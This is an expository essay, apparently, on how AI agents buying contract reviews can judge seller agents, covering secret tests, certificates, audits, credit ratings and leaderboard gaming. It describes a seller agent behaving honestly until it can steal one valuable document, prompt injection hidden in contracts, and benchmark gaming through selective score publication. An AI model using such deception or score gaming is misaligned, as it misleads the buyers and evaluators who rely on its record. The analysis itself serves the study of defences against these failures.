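The buyer can then mix these tests secretly into its normal orders, which also discourages an operator from switching to a cheaper model after passing an entry test. Suppose one order in ten is a secret test, each review sells for $92, and the buyer leaves after one wrong answer. Switching from the $8 model to the $2 one saves the operator $6 per order. It also raises the chance of a wrong answer from 8% to 45%, which raises the chance of losing the customer on any given order by 3.7 percentage points. The switch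 doesn't pay if the customer's future orders are worth more than 6/0.037, or about $162, to the operator, which is the profit from only about two honest reviews at $84 each.

Secret tests are the most promising remedy, at least for accuracy, because the operator has to do good work on every order it can't identify as a test. But the buyer uses a tenth of its orders on answers it already has, and even a reliable seller will eventually fail a test, after 125 orders on average. Secret tests help much less with leaks, because at one test in every ten orders, the buyer would need 30,000 orders to run 3,000 tests.

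### Small jobs before large ones

A buyer can also start a new seller on small jobs and move on to larger ones if those go well. This limits what the buyer can lose at the start, and an unreliable seller will probably make a mistake before anything important depends on it. Tomašev and colleagues add that irreversible tasks call for tighter control, and that tasks needing little background information are safer to give to less trusted agents. For example, a buyer could send a new seller only a contract's indemnification clauses, with the parties' names removed.

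An agent's performance on small jobs is weaker evidence of how it will handle large ones than it seems. An agent that handles three-page contracts well may lose track in an eighty-page one. OpenAI similarly concluded, after pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, that tests should match the mix and length of the tasks the model will really do.

A seller that is waiting to cheat on one large job is harder to screen out. Until that job arrives, it behaves exactly like an honest seller, so every small job it completes has a likelihood ratio of 1. It loses no money by waiting, since buyers pay for the small jobs. Suppose that 50% of sellers are reliable and honest, 45% are unreliable, and 5% are as accurate as the honest sellers but are waiting for a document worth stealing. A long run of small jobs weeds out nearly all the unreliable sellers and none of the waiting ones. The waiting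 sellers then make up about 9% of those left, so the buyer gives its most valuable contract to someone from a group with a higher share of thieves than the original pool.

The seller's hope of future business gives the buyer some protection. If an operator values next month's income at 90% of this month's and expects to earn $84 a month from a customer, that customer's future orders are worth 9 × $84 = $756 today. The operator then has a reason not to steal a document worth less than $756 to it, or somewhat more if other customers would also hear of the theft. A draft merger agreement could easily be worth far more. The buyer can keep each job below this limit and raise the stakes only as the relationship becomes more valuable. This makes betrayal unprofitable, but it doesn't reveal which sellers would betray the buyer if they could profit from it.

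### Who pays for testing

Under x402, the buyer pays for each test as it does for any other order. It also pays a lawyer for the correct answers, unless it has old reviews to reuse.

Suppose the buyer tests sellers one after another, drops each at its first mistake, and stops when one gets five contracts right. On average, this takes about nine test reviews, which cost $66 at $7.35 each. If all sellers charge the same for the larger contract, the buyer gains about $16 per contract by hiring a seller that passed instead of one picked at random. The buyer therefore needs at least five such contracts to recover the cost of testing, even if the known answers are free. Many x402 purchases cost less than 10 cents, and for these the tests would cost several times as much as the purchase.

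Sellers could offer the tests for free, but this would be expensive. In this example, a reliable seller would do about $52 of unpaid work for every buyer it won over, and some buyers would pass off real contracts as tests to get free work.

Each buyer also tests less than would be best for buyers as a group. Ten buyers with one contract each would gain a total of about $159 from a single $66 round of testing, if the seller could handle all their work, but none of them would pay $66 to gain $16. A buyer that did pay would have little reason to publish the result, because its competitors would benefit without sharing the cost. If it also published the test contracts, sellers could learn the answers.

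The shortfall is worst for rare safety failures. No buyer of $92 reviews will spend $22,000 to check for leaks, but 10,000 buyers could split the cost at $2.20 each if they trusted one tester to do it for them.

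## Certificates from third parties

Buyers seldom share the cost of a tester, so the seller usually pays for one and shows buyers a certificate. A certificate is a third party's pass-or-fail statement that an agent or its operator meets a standard.

### When a certificate is worth believing

The exam badge in the earlier examples worked because the examiner marked the contracts honestly. A real certifier is a business with its own interests, so buyers can use its certificate to tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones only if three conditions hold. First, the standard has to relate to the quality the buyer cares about. A certificate for encrypted storage, for example, is no evidence that an agent understands indemnification clauses. Second, the certifier has to check the agent itself, not just the operator's answers to a questionnaire. Third, the certifier has to lose more by passing a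 bad applicant than it earns by doing so.

That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a certifier has 100 clients that each pay $5,000 a year, and a scandal would cost it $500,000. Each bad agent it passes has a 1.2% chance of causing the scandal. Passing one bad agent earns the certifier $5,000 but costs it $6,000 on average, so it does better to refuse. But it can lose its reputation only once. If 50 of the 100 clients are bad, passing them all earns $250,000 and leads to a scandal 45% of the time, which costs about $227,000 on average, so the certifier does better to pass them all. A certifier that has already passed many bad agents has less reason to refuse the next one.

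A certifier that never lies may still choose to reveal very little. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri studied a monopoly certifier that can learn a seller's quality perfectly and decides in advance what to charge and what to disclose. In the earlier example, contract reviewers come in five equally common grades, and their reviews are worth between $55 and $95. Suppose such a certifier can test these reviewers at no cost and charges them all the same fee.

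| What the certifier reveals | Most profitable fee | Sellers that pay | Income from the five sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's exact grade | $15 | the top three | $45 |
| Only that the seller meets a minimum, which all five do | $20 | all five | $100 |

Weaker sellers won't pay for exact grades that confirm their weakness. With the vague certificate, buyers pay $75 for any certified seller, the average for all five, and assume that an uncertified seller is as bad as the worst. The certifier can therefore charge every seller $20, which leaves each with $55. Buyers learn nothing about which sellers are better, and the certifier takes all the extra money that good work brings in.

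Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can push them to reveal everything they learn about sellers. That depends on buyers rewarding the more informative certificate. If sellers choose the certifier and buyers can't tell strict certifiers from lax ones, competition may favour the lax ones.

### The websites with a privacy seal

In the late 1990s, web shoppers couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar site would misuse their details, which is much the same problem a buyer agent has now. TRUSTe, a certifier founded with the support of internet companies, let approved sites display its privacy seal for a yearly fee of up to $7,999.

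*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer. The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites and used safety data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered on an isolated virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

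| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A trustworthy site was less than half as likely to have the seal as an untrustworthy one (a likelihood ratio of 0.45). A shopper who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

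Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the wrong customers. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, since a site that people already trust hardly needs one. The seal was also easy to get, because TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, and several of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. By its own account, none of the 3,416 complaints users had sent it since January 2003 required a site to change anything. In the terms used for badges, the seal cost both types about the same and earned the bad type more, which is the reverse of the separating condition.

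Sites with a seal tend to be complicated commercial ones, which can fail automatic tests in more ways than simple pages can, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on the list in January 2006, which included less popular sites. Both figures reflect how the sites behaved when SiteAdvisor tested them, which was after 1998. If the early members behaved as well in 1998, they gave the seal a good reputation that later members could profit from until the public noticed the decline.

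TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. It said it erred towards rating companies trustworthy, whereas SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. Of the four offenders Edelman had named, TRUSTe said two had left the programme and a third had never been in it, but had appeared on the member list because of a database error. The fourth still had its certificate.

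About 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to be database errors for the gap to disappear, so that objection is the weaker one. TRUSTe's objection to the measure is stronger. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data and offer a choice, but it did not forbid them to send hundreds of emails or distribute adware, so a site could keep every promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. But the seal then fails the first condition for a believable certificate, because shoppers took it as a sign of a decent business and TRUSTe was certifying something narrower.

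BBBOnline, which issued a rival seal, checked applicants more thoroughly. They had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a network that handles complaints about firms, and have a satisfactory record there. Of the 287 sites with this seal, 3 (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Seven would be expected at the average rate, but the difference is not statistically significant, so Edelman's conclusion that the seal had positive but limited value is uncertain. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than those without it, but this difference is not significant either.

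BBBOnline's seal was stricter than TRUSTe's but did not win the market. BBBOnline had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to newcomers. TRUSTe's seal survived because some users still trusted it. Buyer agents could keep a worthless certificate in use in the same way, since several of the models in the mock shop favoured any product with a badge.

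### The factories that hired their own auditors

The TRUSTe study compares sites that chose to apply with sites that didn't, so it can't show the effect of changing how the certifier is paid. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested such a change.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, by an auditor the factory chose and paid. The formal safeguards were strong. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But an audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than taking the pollution readings would have cost. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

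Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and randomly put the rest under a new one for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
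2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more (52,500 rupees per audit, compared with 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

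Near the end, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The airborne dust readings show how the auditors had been cheating. Auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, in 73% of cases, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading just below the limit attracts little attention, and an auditor can write one down without measuring anything.

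Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

These figures give a rough idea of how much more a reader could learn from a compliant report under the new system. Auditors reported about 65% of readings over the limit as compliant under the old system and about 14% under the new one. If they never reported a clean reading as a violation, the likelihood ratio of a compliant report rose from about 1.5 to about 7. The factories, equipment and legal limits were the same in both cases.

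The new system also reduced pollution. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under it. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The better certificate improved quality because the regulator acted on it. In a market for contract reviews, buyers would have to act on certificates by paying uncertified sellers less.

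The experiment can rule out the explanation that more honest auditors had joined the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories where the researchers had assigned it than at factories that had hired it.

The Gujarat experiment cannot separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory under the new system got all of them. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began only in the second year. Duflo and colleagues find signs that it improved reports further, though they did not randomise it. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe, and with back-checks alone, factories would still seek out lenient auditors. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the readings. The experiment therefore gives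 no evidence that any one part would work without the others.

### A standard for AI agents

Certifiers have begun to sell certificates for agents. The best known is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work on it, the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Certification involves thousands of hostile test scenarios based on real incidents. These include prompt injection, so the standard addresses the threat of instructions hidden in a contract.

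KPMG lists Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, and the coding tool Cursor among the holders of the AIUC-1 certificate. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, added AIUC-1 certificates to a public registry, where buyers can confirm that a certificate is genuine without relying on the seller's card.

The work is divided as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
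| Writing the standard | AIUC |
| Approving the auditors | AIUC |
| Choosing which agent to certify, and which auditor to hire | the company that sells the agent |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Collecting documents and writing the report | the auditor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, finds conflicts of interest in this arrangement similar to those in the Gujarat study. The seller picks the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller also decides what the certificate covers, including which tools and data. AIUC also earns money from the companies it approves. Its founders answer that they sell insurance for certified agents, so a bad certificate would cost them money.

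The arrangement is still better than the old one in Gujarat in one respect. The auditor the seller chose doesn't run the technical tests, so a lenient auditor can't invent the scores. The conflict of interest is mostly AIUC's own, and no one seems to repeat the tests the way the colleges in Gujarat repeated the readings.

According to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC also helps applicants close gaps before it tests them, and applicants fix the faults that the tests find before the certificate is issued. CompliancePoint, a consultancy, estimates that a well-prepared company can finish the process in five to ten weeks. The repairs may make agents much safer, but they also make the certificate harder to interpret. An operator can block the particular attacks in the test but not similar ones, and an agent that needed three rounds of repairs gets the same certificate as one that needed none.

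Companies can meet some of the requirements with documents alone. Under the section on effects on society, for example, they must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look closely at such controls.

AIUC-1 mainly helps the buyer of a contract review judge an agent's safety claims. An agent with the certificate has at least been tested against planted instructions that somebody else wrote, which an Agent Card can't show. But the standard applies to agents of every kind, and passing it doesn't show whether an agent gets indemnification clauses right 92% of the time or 55%. No one has yet published a comparison like Edelman's of the failure rates of agents with and without the certificate, so its likelihood ratio is unknown.

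### SOC 2 and the accountants

Companies that buy software have long asked for a different document, the SOC 2 report. In it, an accountant gives an opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data, including who can open files and whether the company logs access. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. A SOC 2 report is relevant to whether an operator will keep a contract private, but it doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

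*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents, which combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. The two fit together well in principle, because SOC 2 covers the company and AIUC-1 covers the agent. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 some outside backing. Until then, as Zeltser points out, its claim to be a standard had rested on AIUC's own authority. But the partnership doesn't change who pays. A company that wants a SOC 2 report hires its own accountant, just as the Gujarat factories hired their own auditors.

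SOC 2's credibility is under strain for this reason. In March 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported an anonymous post accusing Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of "fake compliance". The author claimed to have worked for a former customer. According to the post, Delve gave customers evidence of board meetings and tests that had never happened, and wrote auditors' conclusions in advance. Delve called the post misleading. It said that it only automates the paperwork, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports, and that the alleged fake evidence was templates to help customers document their own procedures. It added that customers could bring their own auditor or use one from its network.

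These accusations come from one anonymous author, and Delve disputes them. But the arrangement Delve describes in its defence would still create a conflict of interest, because an auditor who gets many clients from a software company has a reason to please that company as well as the client. The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy has warned members about conflicts of interest with companies that supply such software.

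The profession has responded with more checking. According to CertPro, a compliance firm, AICPA guidance encourages accountants who review one another's work to look at several SOC 2 reports from any firm that produces a large number, and to ask whether templates and automation have replaced judgement. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, but the engineers there measured the pollution again, whereas these reviewers look at the auditor's files, so a well-forged file could pass. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

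### Making auditors independent

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. The proposals don't cover the sellers in an agent registry, but most seller agents run on these companies' models. To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between AI companies and audit firms wait out a cooling-off period. It also recommends exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

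The evidence from Gujarat supports some of these proposals more than others. Disclosure looks weakest, because everyone there already knew who paid the auditors, and the false reports continued. Limits on how long an auditor could serve the same factory didn't prevent false reports either. The proposals on payment and on the choice of auditor are closest to what worked.

A registry could apply the same scheme to agents by collecting a listing fee from every seller, drawing a tester at random for each one and paying the tester from the common fund. A second tester would repeat a fifth of the exams without notice, preferably using contracts that look like ordinary orders, and the first tester's pay would depend on how well the results matched. These repeat tests are easier to run on agents than in a factory, because the second tester can send its contracts within minutes and the seller can't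 tell who sent them.

Random assignment would be harder to enforce for AI agents than it was in Gujarat, where the law required factories to be audited and those in the experiment had to use the auditor they were given. An operator that dislikes its assigned tester can take its agent to a certifier that lets it choose. Random assignment would therefore work only if buyers, or the marketplaces they use, refused to accept any other kind of certificate. It would also cost more, since the flat fee in Gujarat was almost twice the going rate.

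### What a yearly certificate is worth when the model changes every month

A factory's boiler is much the same from one year to the next, but an agent may change several times between audits.

Suppose that a certificate leaves the buyer agent 90% sure that a seller is reliable on the day of the test. Suppose also that the operator updates the agent every month, and that each update has a 5% chance of making a reliable agent unreliable. The 5% is only for illustration, and the calculation ignores agents that improve. On the larger contract, the value of a review then falls as follows:

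| Months since the test | Chance that the seller is reliable | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | $88.30 |
| 3 | 77% | $83.55 |
| 6 | 66% | $79.48 |
| 12 | 49% | $72.99 |

By the end of the year, the buyer would do no better with the certified seller than with a seller picked at random on the day of the test, a choice worth $73.50. If the certifier repeated the full test every three months and withdrew the certificate from agents that failed, the figure would not fall below about 77%.

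AIUC-1 includes technical retests every quarter between its yearly audits, but the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, model version and tools the audit covered. A buyer agent could do both automatically if the registry published the results and the audit's scope in a form that software can read.

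A certifier's promise to retest also needs checking. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it rechecked the websites it certified every year, but had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

A stricter solution is to tie the certificate to the agent's hash, like the attested test records described earlier, so that any change to the agent voids it. But an operator that updates monthly would need twelve exams a year, and might delay a security fix to avoid paying for another one. The certifier could reduce the cost by requiring a short retest after small changes and a full exam only after a change of model, but it would then have to decide which changes are small.

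Certificates about the operator last longer than certificates about its agent, because a new model doesn't change who owns the company, where it can be sued or which employees can open customers' files. A SOC 2 report from last spring may still be decent evidence that a seller will keep a contract private, provided the change of model doesn't mean the text now goes to a new supplier. A test of how well the seller's agent reads contracts could be out of date within a month.

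## Paid ratings and the record of the credit rating agencies

A rating is a third party's graded opinion of quality or risk. A certificate shows a buyer agent only that a contract-reviewing agent passed, but a rating might place that agent in the second-best of five grades. Grades let buyers pay each seller roughly what its work is worth, and a rater can lower the grade when a seller's agent gets worse. But a rater can also move a doubtful seller up one grade and defend the decision as a matter of judgement, which is harder to challenge than passing an agent that plainly failed.

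Credit rating agencies have sold graded opinions for more than a century. For about half of that time, the companies they grade have paid them.

### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded bonds by their risk, and sold it to investors. No law required anyone to use the grades, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they moved bond prices and reduced the information gap between investors.

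Moody's began charging the companies and governments that issue bonds for their ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, investors read the ratings for free. Many people attribute the change to the photocopier, which made it easier for subscribers to share published grades with people who hadn't paid for them. Grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to the "speculative" grades. Many pension funds are not allowed to buy speculative bonds, and banks and insurers may have to hold more capital against them.

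*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes the conflict between investors, who want accurate ratings, and issuers, who want favourable ones because a better grade lowers the interest they pay. The operator of an AI agent that reviews contracts would be in the issuer's position if it paid for the agent's rating, because a better grade would let it charge more.

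### Honest raters, inflated ratings

In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high even if every rater is honest. In their theory of rating shopping, each rater makes an unbiased but imperfect estimate, the seller sees several estimates and publishes only the best, and buyers don't allow for the unpublished ones.

Suppose three raters test a contract reviewer that is right 75% of the time. Each rater is equally likely to report 65%, 75% or 85%, so its reports are correct on average. The three reports can combine in 27 equally likely ways. The highest is 85% in 19 of them, 75% in seven and 65% in one. A seller that publishes only the highest score will show 81.7% on average. More often than not, it will look better than a rival that is right 80% of the time but bought a single rating.

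A buyer who knew that every seller had picked the best of three ratings could subtract 6.7 points from each. But buyers rarely know how many ratings a seller has seen, and the correction would unfairly lower the scores of sellers that don't shop around for ratings.

The inflation grows with how much raters disagree. If they erred by 2 points instead of 10, it would shrink to 1.3 points. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expected sellers of complicated products to shop for ratings more, because those products are harder to judge. They also expected competition among raters to make the problem worse, since it gives a seller more scores to choose from. With ten raters in this example, the inflation would rise to 9.8 points.

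### When the rater bends

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model raters that may understate risk to win business. Issuers in the model can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors accept ratings without question. A rater weighs the fee it earns today against the business it will lose if investors discover that it inflated a grade.

Suppose a rater earns $1,000 if it gives a weak contract reviewer a good grade and nothing if it refuses, because the seller goes elsewhere. The rater expects to earn $20,000 from future business and would lose all of it if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, inflating the grade costs $2,000 on average, so the rater stays honest. If a new competitor reduces that future business to $8,000, the expected cost falls to $800 and the rater inflates the grade. Even without a competitor, the rater would inflate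 the grade if the chance of exposure were only 2%, because the expected cost would be $400.

Raters are more likely to inflate ratings when buyers are trusting, because a seller gains from a false grade only if someone believes it. Buyer agents may well be trusting, since models in the mock shop favoured products with meaningless badges.

In the 2009 version of *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before the rater offers a grade, and that every rating be made public. The rater then can't lose its fee by giving a low grade, and the issuer can't hide the result. In the three-rater example, buyers could take the mean of all three scores, which would on average be the correct 75%.

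### When S&P changed who paid

S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 provides a rare test of the issuer-pays model, because Moody's had already switched and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

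S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a different explanation. An issuer that hires a rater may give it information that the public lacks, so higher ratings could reflect good news. The study found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also went to companies that later earned higher profits.

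Both accounts could be partly right, because a rater can grade everyone too generously and still rank them more accurately than before. An operator that pays for a rating could let the rater see its agent's instructions and error logs, which it wouldn't show to a stranger, and this could improve the ranking. A buyer of contract reviews might accept somewhat inflated ratings in return for a more accurate ranking.

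### More competition, worse ratings

Politicians and regulators often proposed competition as a way to improve poor ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested that idea using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

Where Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings moved closer to AAA and corresponded less well to the returns that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one estimate, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

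Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew as elsewhere, which suggests that Fitch did not grow mainly where default was hard to predict. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Shopping is unlikely to be the main explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. The results better fit the trade-off between fees and reputation, because an agency that expects less future business has less to lose from a generous rating.

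A registry that invited many raters to compete for sellers' fees could therefore end up with worse ratings, unless buyers rewarded the more informative raters.

### The mortgage-linked securities

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds, many of them linked to mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes losses first, so the top tranche can be safer than the average loan in the pool. The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible.

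Banks had a lot of influence over these ratings. They could run a rating agency's software for free before asking for a rating, and if they disliked the agency's view, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's own model allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger 84% of the time, and 12.1 percentage points larger on average. Among the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the agency raised the AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

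The manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not explain these adjustments, as they might have if analysts had been making sound corrections for factors the model left out. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered more downgrades. The agency also applied a looser standard than it advertised. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. After correcting for both problems, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

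None of this proves that analysts knowingly sold high ratings. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the direct evidence consisted mainly of a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million that regulators examined.

In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of CDOs and similar securities, nearly a third of which had carried its AAA rating (Benmelech and Dlugosz 2010, *The Credit Rating Crisis*). Tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers had shopped for a favorable one. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can't explain most of the collapse.

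*Rating Shopping or Catering?* presents evidence that rating agencies matched one another's leniency. When a competitor made more generous assumptions about a CDO, an agency was more likely to raise its own rating above what its model allowed. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. A second rating adds little protection if the second agency is trying to match the first.

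Honest error also contributed. Benmelech and Dlugosz blame statistical models that failed to allow for many loans defaulting together in a downturn. AI raters could make a similar mistake. Most seller agents depend on models from a few companies, so a flaw in one model could cause hundreds of separately rated agents to fail at once.

### Would it help if someone else paid?

Ordinary corporate ratings were still useful when issuers paid for them. Even where competition was strongest, a speculative grade more than doubled a company's estimated chance of default. The CDO ratings failed far more badly, and CDOs were newer and harder to judge than a single company's debt.

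Investors who pay for ratings have biases too. An investor who owns a bond wants it rated highly, while one betting against it wants a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that participants' ratings were biased towards their clients' positions, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. A marketplace that rated agents for buyers might similarly favour the agents that earned it the most commission.

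Removing a rater's reason to inflate grades doesn't give it a reason to work hard. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that raters inflate grades to win their business, but argues that ending payment by issuers would not by itself make ratings more accurate. In Gujarat, the change in who paid the auditors came with a check on their work, in which engineers repeated their readings.

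*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* puts more blame on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays for them. If the law lets a bank hold less capital against an AAA tranche, the bank benefits from the rating even if it doesn't believe the rating is right. A company that told its buyer agents to hire only sellers with a score of 80 or more would create a similar problem. Sellers would pay a lot to move from 79 to 80, and employees could satisfy the rule without asking whether the score was right.

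### Picking the best of 27

AI developers can shop for scores without paying a rater, by entering many versions of a model and publishing the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

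Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

The researchers also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

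Publishing the best of several different versions is partly legitimate, because the winner may really be better. Buyers benefit if the company then sells that version, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it would.

An operator could do the same with a contract reviewer. Suppose it enters identical copies of an unreliable agent, which is right 55% of the time, and publishes only the best score. If each copy gets different contracts, the published score will on average be about:

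| Contracts in the test | 1 copy | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 100 | 55% | 59% | 63% | 65% |
| 400 | 55% | 57% | 59% | 60% |

Even with 27 attempts at a short test, the unreliable agent usually doesn't get near 92%. Selection is more misleading when the agents are close in quality, as the leading models often are. Longer tests help because luck affects their results less.

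A company can also train a model specifically to rank higher. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Arena data. A model whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a test built from similar requests, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without any. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once. The first is essentially the disclosure rule that Bolton and colleagues proposed for credit ratings.

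### When the evaluator needs the money

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore what might happen if an evaluator depended on fees from the companies it evaluates, a problem known as evaluator capture. Six simulated AI companies compete for customers over 40 rounds, and language models make their strategic decisions. In the version with capture, companies can pay to submit up to ten entries per round and keep the best score. Those that pay also get early information about how new tests award points.

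In both runs, capture widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served their users, by 0.011 in one run and 0.008 in the other. One company gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety.

This evidence is weak because two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but can't reliably show its size. Dave and colleagues also built the selection of best scores into the simulation and made early access strong enough to have a visible effect. When they replaced the language models with simple rules, capture appeared to make the market more concentrated instead of less, although neither result was firm.

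An evaluator can also depend on a developer that pays it nothing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers often control access to their models and provide the free credits researchers use to run tests. An evaluator that could lose both has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer. Buyers should therefore ask who pays an evaluator and what it could lose by publishing a bad result.

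### A proposed trust score for agents

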